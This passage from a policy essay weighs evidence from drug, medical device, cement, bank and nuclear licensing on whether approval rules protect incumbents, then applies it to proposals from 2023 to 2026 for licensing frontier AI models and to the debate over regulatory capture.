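A more positive defence of approval is that it creates the trust a market needs. Peltzman himself set out the reasoning in a footnote. If buyers can't tell useful drugs from useless ones, many would pay for an independent opinion. But a private evaluator can't easily stop people who haven't paid from learning the result, and if the drug companies pay, buyers may doubt it. An official certificate could solve both problems, and if it raised demand for new drugs by enough to outweigh compliance costs, more new drugs would appear. In Peltzman's data the number fell, so any trust approval created was not enough to offset the costs.

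Approval could still help unknown companies compete by giving customers a reason to trust them. A hospital may buy from a famous company on its name alone, so an official certificate would be worth more to an unknown one. Thomas's findings suggest that among drug companies this benefit was much too small to offset the burden on research. It might be larger for AI developers if customers worried about security and the certificate took weeks to obtain instead of years.

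### Medical devices, and the cost of going first

Being first can be a disadvantage for a device company. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first company with a new type of device spent 34 percent longer in review than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. An earlier version of the paper, based on approvals from 1977 to 2007, compared each pioneer with the next company to enter.

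The novelty of the technology made little difference to how long the review took, but written guidance did. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that Stern looked at nine devices for which the FDA published what an application should contain and how the agency would judge it. After the guidance came out, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. Pioneers seem to have been waiting partly for the agency to work out what to ask them.

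In AI, a leading lab would usually be the first to submit a model with a new and worrying ability. It would have to wait while the agency designed the tests, while its competitors could prepare for tests that already existed. Some observers measure the leaders' advantage in months, so a review that gave followers even a few months could erase much of it. Approval would then slow the leaders more than the companies just behind them, which is the opposite of what the critics expect.

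But small companies don't necessarily gain from this. Stern estimates that the delay costs the pioneer more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market, and finds that small firms are less often pioneers. A company short of money may leave the first application to somebody else. A newcomer that can only afford to follow is at a serious disadvantage in a business where most of the value lies in being first.

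Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happens when the FDA relaxes its review of medical devices. The agency sorts devices into classes, from Class I (lightest review) to Class III (strictest), and sometimes moves a type of device down a class. Rogers used FDA records, patents and health insurance claims to compare the types the agency moved with types it left alone. Lighter review led to more and better inventions, especially from smaller and less experienced firms, and to more market entry.

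Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* summarizes an earlier version of the paper and reports the size of the effect. When a device type moved from Class III to Class II, companies filed about 15 more patents a year, on top of the 8 they had been filing. They also introduced 2.3 more new devices a year, on top of 0.5. New entrants accounted for roughly 30 percent of the extra devices, or about 0.7 a year, and companies already in the market accounted for the other 1.6. The strict review had therefore both kept newcomers out and held established companies back, much as Thomas found for drugs.

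The evidence on safety and prices is less settled. The earlier version found little change in procedure prices and noisy results for injuries and malfunctions. The 2025 version reports lower prices and no increase in severe adverse events, with a decrease for mature technologies and where companies faced greater legal liability. In any case, Rogers studied well-established types of device. In a presentation of the study, he calls the case for review before sale compelling for risky and radically new technologies, which frontier AI resembles much more closely. His findings on entry may not transfer fully either. Lighter paperwork lets many companies build variants of a familiar device, but few can pay for a frontier training run.

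### From drugs to AI models

The features of drug regulation that carry over most easily to AI are mandatory approval before sale, an expert agency that decides whether to grant it, and large companies that know how to prepare an application. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, attributes the FDA's strength to its power to block sales. Fines are a minor expense for a very rich company, but a company that can't sell its product has to cooperate.

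An AI agency would probably inherit the FDA's weaknesses as well. By one 2022 estimate, fees from applicants paid for 65 percent of the FDA's work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to use them. The AI Now Institute also warns about consultancies that work for both a regulator and the companies it regulates, and gives Accenture as one example. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. These arrangements could lead to lax enforcement, which would protect the leading labs by leaving them alone.

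The length of drug approval does not carry over to AI. Drug companies spend years on clinical trials, and the FDA's own review averaged about 27 months after 1967, according to Grabowski and colleagues. A frontier model delayed that long would be out of date before anyone could buy it. An AI review would have to take weeks or a few months, so the delay would do proportionately less harm to a small company.

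Patents protect a drug company from direct copies, so it can hope to recover the cost of waiting for approval. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that more companies entered and prices fell after regulators lowered the barriers to generic drugs in 2017, but that easier entry for generics discourages the invention of new drugs. AI developers have no protection comparable to drug patents, so if one lab's model is stuck in review, a rival can train something similar while it waits.

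The FDA evaluates whether a drug works for its stated use. A general-purpose model has no list of stated uses, and proposals for AI approval mostly concern whether a model is dangerous, so they are more like the drug law of 1938 than the law of 1962. Grabowski and Vernon note that under the older law, reviews took about seven months and companies introduced over 50 new drugs a year by the end of the 1950s. The studies of the 1962 amendments measure the effect of adding proof of effectiveness, control of trials and open-ended review to an existing safety review. They do not measure the effect of a safety check alone, which could be a good deal less burdensome.

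A lab can use an unreleased AI model to help develop the next one, which a drug company can't do with a drug under review. Requiring a licence to sell AI models would therefore slow the leading labs less than drug approval slowed the drug companies, unless the licence also covered training and internal use.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, covers training partly for this reason. It takes its procedure mainly from aircraft certification. A developer that planned to use more computation than a set threshold would first need permission to train. Its application would describe the model, the timetable, the expected abilities and the security measures. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements for the model and an experiment to test each one. The regulator would then check the results and set the conditions for release.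 The proposal names unapproved internal use as one of the main enforcement problems.

Small firms would mostly avoid the approval requirement because they train below the threshold. In 2024 the most capable models cost over $100 million to train, and *Certified Safe* expected that to rise to $1 billion by 2027. It considers the small number of such models an advantage because a regulator could examine each one. The concentration that worries the critics therefore helps make approval practical. The proposal also recommends handling information securely, so that one company's secrets don't reach another, and researching ways to keep the regulatory burden low.

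Even a well-funded start-up would take its first frontier model through the same steps as a lab on its tenth, but without the familiarity that shortens reviews in Carpenter's model.

The AI Now Institute doubts that computation is the right test, because a system's danger depends on where people use it. It lists other ways to decide which systems need scrutiny, including their risk class and whether a company sells them. Either could bring in small companies that a computation threshold leaves out. A start-up selling a medical diagnosis model trained with little computation might then need approval, which it would not need under *Certified Safe*.

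## Cement plants, new banks and nuclear reactors

Drug approval slowed both large and small companies, though unequally. A rule on American cement plants came closer to what critics of AI regulation describe. It seems to have made entering the market more expensive and left companies already there better off.

Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers rarely ship it far. Shipping a ton cost $5.79 for trips under 50 miles and $25.85 for 500 miles or more, while the average price was about $67. The United States therefore has many regional cement markets. The median market has four firms, so a single new plant makes a big difference to prices.

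In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require every large polluter to have an operating permit, which meant monitoring equipment and regular reports. Anyone who built a new plant also had to pay engineers to study its effects on local air and water, and the plant had to pass an extra round of certification. Industry sources put the cost of the study and certification at $5 million to $10 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took 12 years to issue final limits on the newly regulated pollutants, so in the meantime a ton of cement cost no more to make than before.

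### How Ryan estimated the cost of entry

Ryan (2012) used this delay in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* to study a rule that changed the cost of entering the market but not the cost of production. He had no direct data on entry costs, so he inferred them from companies' behaviour in four steps.

1. He took records of every American cement plant from 1980 to 1998 and estimated how customers respond to prices. He also estimated how likely a firm is to build, expand or close a plant, given its own capacity and its competitors'.
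2. He assumed that each firm does what earns it the most over the long run, and searched for the costs that would make the firms' actual behaviour their best choice. To check this, he compared their behaviour with 1,250 slightly different strategies. If the costs are right, none of these should have earned a firm more.
3. He calculated what a new plant would be worth to its owner. If a plant would be worth a lot and still hardly anyone builds one, then building one must be expensive. He did this separately for the years before and after the amendments.
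4. He put the old and the new cost of entry into the model in turn and simulated the same market with each.

Firms entered 15 times before the amendments and four times after them. From these counts and the value of a plant, Ryan estimated that the average sunk cost of entry, which a firm can't recover if it later leaves, rose 22 percent, from $183 million to $223 million. The increase matters most for firms that find a cheap opportunity, since those are the firms that enter. The chance of finding one that costs less than $50 million fell from 9.6 percent to 3.8 percent. Production costs and the cost of adding capacity did not change significantly.

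The estimated increase of about $41 million is at least four times what industry sources said the certification would cost. The rest could come from delay and legal uncertainty, or from something unrelated to the amendments.

The table shows Ryan's simulation of a typical market that already has two firms and room for two more. Profit is the value today of all future earnings.

| | Old cost of entry | New cost of entry |
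|---|---|---|
| Years with four firms, out of 200 | 132 | 78 |
| Average price per ton | $66.82 | $68.36 |
| Average tons sold per year | 3.12 million | 3.00 million |
| Profit of the larger incumbent | $549 million | $580 million |

The larger incumbent can gain from the permit requirement, even though it has to pay for a permit, because it faces fewer competitors for decades. Ryan values that benefit at about $33 million (he averages over many samples of the data, so the figure differs a little from the table). The incumbent comes out ahead if its permit costs less than that, and the EPA expected a cost of no more than $5 million per plant. Counting only compliance costs would miss this benefit and show a loss of up to $5 million. The standard error is $19 million, however, so the data don't rule out a gain close to zero.

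Ryan also simulated a market with no firms in it yet, where the higher cost of entry reduced producers' profits from about $44 million to $33 million because every firm had to pay it. A rule that raises the cost of entry therefore benefits only companies that are already in the market when it takes effect. In AI, such a rule would help today's leaders more than it would have helped them before any of them had a model to sell.

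Ryan estimates that the economy as a whole lost about $30 million in each market that already had firms, or at least $810 million across 27 markets. His upper figure of $3.2 billion assumes that the whole industry had to start again from nothing, and he gives it little weight as a national estimate. Neither figure includes the benefits of cleaner air, which could be larger than the loss.

Ryan assumes that firms in every region respond to one another in the same way, which lets him combine data from all the markets. Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016) developed tests for whether markets can be combined this way and applied them to the cement data. In an earlier version of their work, the assumption failed at the usual 5 percent level, apparently because of a few unusual markets, but passed once they left those markets out.

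In the grid, cement belongs with the barber's licence, which burdened new barbers but not established ones. The simulated incumbents grew, and the average firm was about 7 percent larger under the higher cost of entry. But the study measures capacity and prices, not how fast cement technology improved. It also offers little support for the charge about motive. Companies can gain from one part of a law while fighting another, and legal opposition from the Portland Cement Association, the industry's trade body, was one reason that no firm had changed its production process by 2009.

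### The missing new banks

Americans founded more than 130 banks a year on average from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. Many people blamed the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. A year earlier, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had also tightened a rule that applied only to new banks, requiring them to keep to their approved business plan for seven years instead of three.

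Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, looked at other possible causes, including low interest rates. A bank earns money on the gap between what it charges borrowers and what it pays depositors, and the gap tends to shrink when rates are very low. Unlike a new bank, an old one still has loans from years when rates were higher. New banks also keep about a fifth of their assets in short-term loans to other banks, whose return closely follows the Federal Reserve's policy rate. From 1984 to 2013, the correlation between that rate and the profit margin on interest was 0.92 for new banks and 0.27 for large established ones.

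To separate the causes, Adams and Gramlich used records of about 3,100 counties from 1976 to 2013. They estimated the chance that a new bank would open in a county in a given year, based on the interest rate and the county's population, income and growth. They also included a marker for each major change in banking law, with a single marker covering every year from 2010 on. A version of the model that starts in 1999 and adds unemployment and credit records predicts 136 new banks for 2006, close to the actual 145. With the 2013 economy and the effect of the 2010 marker removed, it predicts 34 new banks, 75 percent fewer than it predicts for 2006.

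The estimate for regulation is much less precise. With the healthy economy of 2006 and the 2010 marker switched on, the model predicts only nine new banks, a fall of 94 percent. The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because either cause alone would have put off many of the same founders. If the economy leaves a quarter of 136 new banks and the change in 2010 leaves a sixteenth of those, about two remain. But the marker picks up everything that was different after 2010, including near-zero interest rates and a new fear of risk, so Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anything from none of the decline to more than nine-tenths of it.

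Two other facts suggest that the rules for new banks were not the only reason so few new banks opened. Established banks also opened far fewer branches in new areas, even though the FDIC's longer probation did not apply to them. And banks' overhead costs, where most compliance spending should appear, did not rise noticeably as a share of their assets.

#### What happened when interest rates rose

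Events since then have weakened the case for interest rates as the main cause. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent in July 2023, and the income of small local banks rose, but hardly any new banks opened. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) reports an average of fewer than seven new banks a year from 2010 to 2024, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006.

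They compared the number of new banks in each year from 1960 to 2023 with measures of the economy, regulation, technology and population. Investment in information technology had the largest effect. The model predicts 182 new banks in a year when every measure is average, and 88 fewer if technology investment is one standard deviation higher. A bank with a good phone app can serve a distant town without a branch, so there is less reason to start a bank there. The model predicts 57 fewer new banks for a one standard deviation increase in the capital that new banks start with, and 34 fewer for the same increase in the number of pages of federal regulation.

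These estimates also have weaknesses. The page count covers regulation of the entire economy, and technology spending has risen for decades, so it could be a proxy for almost anything else that grew over the same period. When Jones and colleagues added a measure of online and mobile banking, technology spending in general no longer had a significant effect. That fits their explanation, but it also shows how hard it is to separate one trend from another.

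Regulation seems to weigh more on small banks. Jones and colleagues found that the smaller a bank is, the more it spends on overheads for each dollar of assets, and they expect new rules to hit new and small banks hardest because those banks have fewer staff to share the work. The FDIC counted 157 new rules and programmes for small local banks from 2008 to 2019, or one every 28 days. A columnist in American Banker, a trade newspaper, draws on a study from Richmond to argue that regulatory policy contributed significantly to the shortage of new banks. The columnist thinks that regulators tightened their standards during the recession, which would hold back founders even if no rule became more expensive to follow.

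But lifting the heavier burden on small banks might not bring them back. Jones and colleagues estimate that a substantial cut in both regulation and the capital needed to open a bank would add between five and 13 new banks a year (their article gives both figures). That is a large increase on the nine that opened in 2023, but it would leave the total far below the earlier average of 185. Both studies come from the Federal Reserve System, which is one of the regulators.

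Banking therefore has no clear place in the grid. It belongs with cement if regulation caused most of the decline, and with the restaurants that post their prices if regulation had little to do with it. A fall in the number of new frontier developers after an AI law would be just as hard to interpret, because the price of computing and the mood of investors could have changed in the same year.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that when the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, took effect in 2018, websites dropped small technology vendors more readily than large ones, which raised concentration among the vendors. The overall rise had faded by the end of that year, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

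### Reactors, where everyone slowed down

Under the original American rules, a company needed a construction permit to build a nuclear reactor and then a separate licence to operate it, so it could spend years building a plant without knowing whether it would be allowed to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to reform this in 1989, and companies can now apply for a combined licence that covers both stages.

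EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, from the government's Energy Information Administration, lists what became of every American order for a reactor since 1953.

| Outcome by the end of 2003 | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Cancelled | 124 |
| In working order | 104 |
| Shut down | 28 |
| Still pending | 3 |
| Total ordered | 259 |

No US utility ordered a reactor in the 25 years after 1978. Even after the reform, applicants waited a long time. By the end of 2011 the NRC had received 18 applications for combined licences, covering 28 reactors, and had approved none.

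Companies that did get permission took longer to build. According to the EIA, plants that received construction permits between 1965 and 1970 took seven years to build on average, and those with permits from 1973 to 1977 took 11. Construction costs also rose sharply. The delays and higher costs directly hurt established builders such as Westinghouse and General Electric, despite their experience with the regulator, because they made their money by selling new reactors.

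#### Was licensing to blame?

Supporters of nuclear power often blame the regulator, which kept adding safety requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Others point out that demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, which left utilities with plants they no longer needed, and that high interest rates made long projects expensive to finance. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 hardened public opinion and led to stricter rules, but utilities had already stopped ordering reactors.

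Cancellations outside the United States suggest that the NRC was not the only cause. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks energy projects, counts 524 gigawatts of cancelled nuclear capacity worldwide, with 172 gigawatts in the United States and 352 gigawatts in countries where the NRC has no authority. Many of those countries tightened their own rules, though, so this doesn't rule out regulation in general as a cause.

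Licensing delays and high interest rates also make each other worse. In an invented example, a plant costs $700 million to build, and the owner borrows the money in equal yearly amounts at 5 percent interest. If construction takes seven years, the owner owes about $814 million when the plant opens. If it takes 11 years, the debt is about $904 million, so the delay adds about $90 million. At 10 percent interest, the debts are about $949 million and $1,179 million, and the same delay adds about $230 million. The licensing delay and the interest rate both contribute to that $230 million, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

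#### One newcomer's approval

NuScale, an Oregon company, designed a reactor much smaller than the usual kind. The NRC's staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it was only the seventh design the United States had cleared. The other six were all large, traditional reactors.

In World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, NuScale says that it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the information for its application, which ran to over 12,000 pages, and that it supplied another two million pages for the NRC's audits. Few start-ups could have paid for this alone, and NuScale had help from the federal government and a large investor, the engineering company Fluor. But some of the $500 million must have gone on engineering that any safe reactor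 would need, so the figure is an upper limit on the cost of certification.

Despite the approval, NuScale and a group of utilities in Utah and neighbouring states cancelled the company's first planned plant in November 2023, because costs had risen and too few utilities had signed up for the power. By then the plant was expected to cost about $9.3 billion, of which federal support would have covered $4.2 billion. Even if regulation had accounted for all of the $500 million, that would have been only about 5 percent of the plant's cost, and later plants could have used the same certificate.

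NuScale also had to apply again for a revised design, the US460, which the NRC approved in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. After the first review, NRC staff had responded to recommendations from NuScale and the industry for improving reviews. As with new medical devices, the first applicant seems to have paid for some of what the regulator learned, but here NuScale also got some of the benefit.

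Reactors belong in the same cell of the grid as the town that holds a public hearing for every new shop. The main difference from cement is that reactor licensing applied to every new plant, whoever built it, while an incumbent cement maker could enlarge an old plant without the extra certification required for a brand new one. Utilities could also burn coal or gas instead, whereas construction has no close substitute for cement, so the established reactor builders could not make up for lost orders by charging more.

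An AI licence that a company obtains once and keeps would resemble the cement rule. A licence for every new frontier model would be closer to reactor licensing, and the leading labs would need one most often. They would still be better off than the reactor builders, because they could keep selling their existing models while they waited for a new licence.

### What each method can prove

Ryan can use his method to estimate how much incumbents would have earned if entry had stayed cheap, which a count of firms can't show. But the method can't prove that the amendments raised the cost of entry. His evidence for that is mostly timing, so his estimate would include the effect of anything else that discouraged builders after 1990. If the amendments caused only part of the increase in entry costs, they caused only part of the incumbents' gain. He also had only 19 entries to work with.

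Adams and Gramlich had far more data and could estimate quite precisely how local conditions affect the founding of banks. But Dodd-Frank reached every county at once, so they had no unaffected counties for comparison. Their method can show that most of the decline might have happened anyway, but not how much of the rest was due to the law and how much to the crisis that produced it. A rule that applied in only some states would have allowed a much better test.

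Licensing can coincide with a severe slowdown among the leading companies, as it did with nuclear reactors, which is evidence against any claim that strict rules always leave the leaders unharmed. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the slowdown the rules caused. Researchers studying medicines could use Britain as a comparison because it had the same science but different rules. For reactors, the nearest equivalent would be a single design that the same company built at the same time under two regulators.

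## The 2023 proposal to license frontier models

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing AI models when he testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, and an open letter had since asked developers to stop training more powerful models for six months. Instead of a pause, Altman asked for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. As the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *ChatGPT chief calls for AI rules*, he also wanted safety rules and tests that a model would have to pass before release. Outside experts would audit the results.

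The written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was vaguer. It suggested a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration would have been far less burdensome than a licence, since a developer would only have to tell the government what it was doing. A licence to develop would have been more burdensome than most of what Congress has discussed since.

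Several senators supported a federal AI agency, including the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and Congress never created the agency.

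### Who asked for licences, and who didn't

Altman told the senators that the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects. Later that month, he and two colleagues repeated this in an essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed exempting models below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits. The exemption would have covered almost every start-up in 2023, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would have had to cross the threshold and lose it.

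Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a similar plan nine days after the hearing. The plan called for licensing highly capable models and the data centres that host them, and Microsoft already had many such data centres.

Other large companies refused to back licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Google told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should each handle AI in their own field, with a standards body to advise them. Meta, which had begun giving away its model weights, had the most to lose from licensing, and its chief AI scientist became one of the loudest opponents.

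This split fits the critics' theory fairly well. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI had the best model and Microsoft had a share in its success, while Google, Meta and IBM were behind. If a licence mainly hurts companies that have to catch up, one would expect this split. But each company could also have believed what it said, since a firm that gives its models away will find it easy to think that open models are safe.

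### The charge of capture

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in start-ups, borrowed an old analogy from the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because they sold illegal drink. In his account, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are the chief executives who would profit if the government protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source competition. The analogy implies that even if the Baptists are honest and right, the bootleggers will get more of what they want, because they have money and know which details matter.

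In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of trying to capture the regulation of the industry. He was more worried that rules against open models would leave a handful of companies in control of a technology everyone would depend on.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that licensing would work. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), they pointed out that the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. A threshold that covers three companies one year may cover dozens a few years later, and anyone willing to break the law could eventually train such a model without a licence. Licensing would also concentrate the law-abiding part of the AI industry in fewer companies, and if most products relied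 on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all. This objection does not depend on the motives of the companies asking for a licence.

The critics had interests of their own. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study presented in 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly when the accuser is a company that stands to gain from weaker rules. Their examples include Andreessen, his investment firm and LeCun. These interests don't refute the critics' arguments, but they do mean that a company's position on a licence, whether for or against, proves little.

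#### What the supporters proposed to do about capture

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, made the case for licensing in much more detail than Altman had. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm, although authorship did not imply that they or their employers agreed with all of it. The paper supported licences only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other kinds of rules looked inadequate. It said that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might burden developers far more than the danger justified.

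The 2023 proposal described a licence to release a model as the more familiar option, since drug companies already need approval to sell a new drug. But it also gave several reasons to license development. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers use models internally and show them to paid testers long before the public sees them. Developers may never sell some models, and instead use them to invent other things to sell. There are also precedents for requiring approval during development. American law requires a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins have to register and accept inspections.

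The proposal warned that regulators might lack expertise, and that even expert regulation can increase the power of incumbents. It said the rules should be designed to combat this. To guard against capture, it suggested consulting many interest groups, relying on independent experts, rotating officials between posts, and making former regulators wait before working for the companies they regulated. It also suggested subsidies for smaller developers.

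Most of these measures would stop a regulator from growing too friendly with the industry. Only the subsidies would make entry cheaper, and they would offset fees better than delays. A government could easily refund the cost of an audit, but would be much less likely to pay for a month of idle computers.

The proposal also discouraged open release. It advised developers to be able to withdraw a released model at short notice, for example by not publishing the weights until doing so seemed safe enough. Developers cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. LeCun's fear that licensing would lead to restrictions on open release therefore had some basis in what its supporters wrote.

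Jeremy Howard, a researcher who teaches people to build AI models, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He argued that no one can make a general-purpose model safe, just as no one can make a pen that is unable to write a threat. He said a regulator trying to guarantee safety would have to keep restricting access until only large companies and the government had the full models and everyone else used limited versions. Howard preferred to regulate what people do with AI. His argument is strongest for models that are useful to many people and only slightly more dangerous than what they already have. It's weaker for a model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because a law against using the weapon applies only once someone uses it.

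### What a company's support proves

People who weren't selling AI models also supported licensing. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, called for a licensing regime. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites a poll from January 2022, before Altman's testimony, in which 52 percent of respondents wanted a regulator to approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs. In a later survey, support was 70 percent. Altman may therefore have been asking for something much of the public already wanted.

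A company's public support for licensing reveals little about its motive, because companies with different motives would offer the same support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of labs seeking an advantage would publicly ask for a licence, as would 60 percent of sincerely worried labs. Someone who thought the two motives equally likely should, after hearing a lab ask, raise the chance that it wants an advantage from 50 to 57 percent. A better test is what the company does when supporting regulation would hurt its business, and OpenAI has been in that position several times.

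In June 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. The company had told European officials in 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. This doesn't strictly contradict Altman's testimony, since he wanted licences only for models above a threshold, and GPT-3 was an old model by the time he testified. But the EU's duties would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, while the American licence was only an idea.

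By 2025 OpenAI had reversed its position on prior approval. At a Senate hearing that May on how the United States could stay ahead in AI, Altman said it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. In September 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. That isn't necessarily a return to its 2023 position, because a company could support some mandatory rules and still oppose licensing. For example, American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a 2026 House draft that would force companies to publish how they find and reduce catastrophic risks but would not require approval before release.

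People have explained this record in at least four ways.

| Explanation | What it leads one to expect | How OpenAI's record fits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wants an advantage over rivals | Support for costly rules, above all prior approval | Well in 2023, badly in 2025 |
| It sincerely fears what its models could do | Support for strict rules even when they delay its own products | Well in 2023, badly in 2025, possibly well in 2026 |
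| It wants one predictable rule | Support for a national law in place of many state laws | Well in 2026; a licence goes further than this motive requires |
| It expects nothing to pass | Strict proposals in public, resistance to bills that might become law | Well in 2023, and with the European lobbying |

OpenAI's reversal in 2025 is hard to explain if the company wanted a licence to keep out competitors, because it gave up the most useful barrier just as competition was growing. It is about as hard to explain if Altman's fears were sincere, since the models had become more capable in the meantime. He may have changed his mind about which danger was greater, unsafe models or losing the lead to China. People within a company also disagree, and the ones who write testimony are often not the ones who lobby in Brussels.

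The wish for a single rule has the most direct evidence, though that evidence concerns the industry as a whole. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that companies asked for federal transparency requirements so that they could follow one guideline instead of several in states such as California, New York and Colorado. A large company can gain from a single rule without hurting anyone, and so can a small one that sells in every state. But the single rule could also be a weak federal one that cancels stronger state rules, so the request could be a form of corrosive capture.

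The explanation that companies support regulation because they expect none to pass is harder to assess. Wei and colleagues write that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, but they base this on press reports. When OpenAI called for a law in 2026, binding rules were unlikely. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, Republican leaders had ruled out regulating the industry while they held the White House and Congress, and Speaker Mike Johnson hoped any guardrails would be "voluntary". OpenAI risked very little by asking for a law then. It will risk more in 2027, when Democrats control both chambers and can pass a bill that OpenAI must either support or fight. The Associated Press notes that it's still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

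### What policy experts worried about

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out whether people who work on AI policy see capture happening. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five people from universities and research organisations, and others from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States and Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

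| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Social and intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda for regulation without asking for a licence, and this is subtler than lobbying for a particular clause. Companies told officials that the United States must avoid regulation to beat China. They also published their own safety policies, which became the starting point for discussions about the law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, where officials are likely to lose because the companies know more and produce the figures.

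Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One said that developers had not yet made money from their products, so they weren't yet trying to build barriers. The other raised the same objection about computing costs, saying that regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business with "billion-dollar training runs". The argument about profits is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have large businesses to protect, but the one about training costs is stronger.

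The interviewees also disagreed about why companies support regulation. One believed that some sincerely want to protect the public. Another suspected that large companies support privacy rules, for instance, when a competitor is in trouble over privacy. The former staffer thought that companies want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. For example, a lab that already employs a testing team would pay almost nothing to comply with a law requiring one, but the law would raise costs for rivals without a team.

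Start-ups also use political influence to shape regulation. Two interviewees brought up the French start-up Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision in the EU act that would have exempted the company. Winning an exemption from a sound rule is regulatory capture, just as it is when a large company writes a bad rule.

Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, and Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random. At the time of the interviews, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose models, so the experts were predicting how companies would behave. Most of them did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. Altman's proposed licence could not count as capture under the study's definition, which requires a policy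 that harms the public, because Congress never adopted it.

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), Metcalf warns that AI safety regulation is susceptible to capture by firms that would use it to enrich themselves at the public's expense. His warning is compatible with the interviews, because a licence could be easy to capture even if most companies would rather not have one. The usual result would then be the weak rules that the experts feared.

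### A charter for every AI company

The broadest current licensing proposal comes from a critic of the large technology companies. On October 1, 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. Her announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), calls the requirements "a mandatory price of entry into the AI industry".

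Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains who would grant the charters. A company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress, and a smaller one would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which charter fees would pay for. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Companies would also have to do the following:

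- prove in isolated government facilities that a high-risk system is safe, and get approval before releasing it
- let federal inspectors order an emergency shutdown
- have executives certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury
- appoint an independent chief safety officer, and give board seats to a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate

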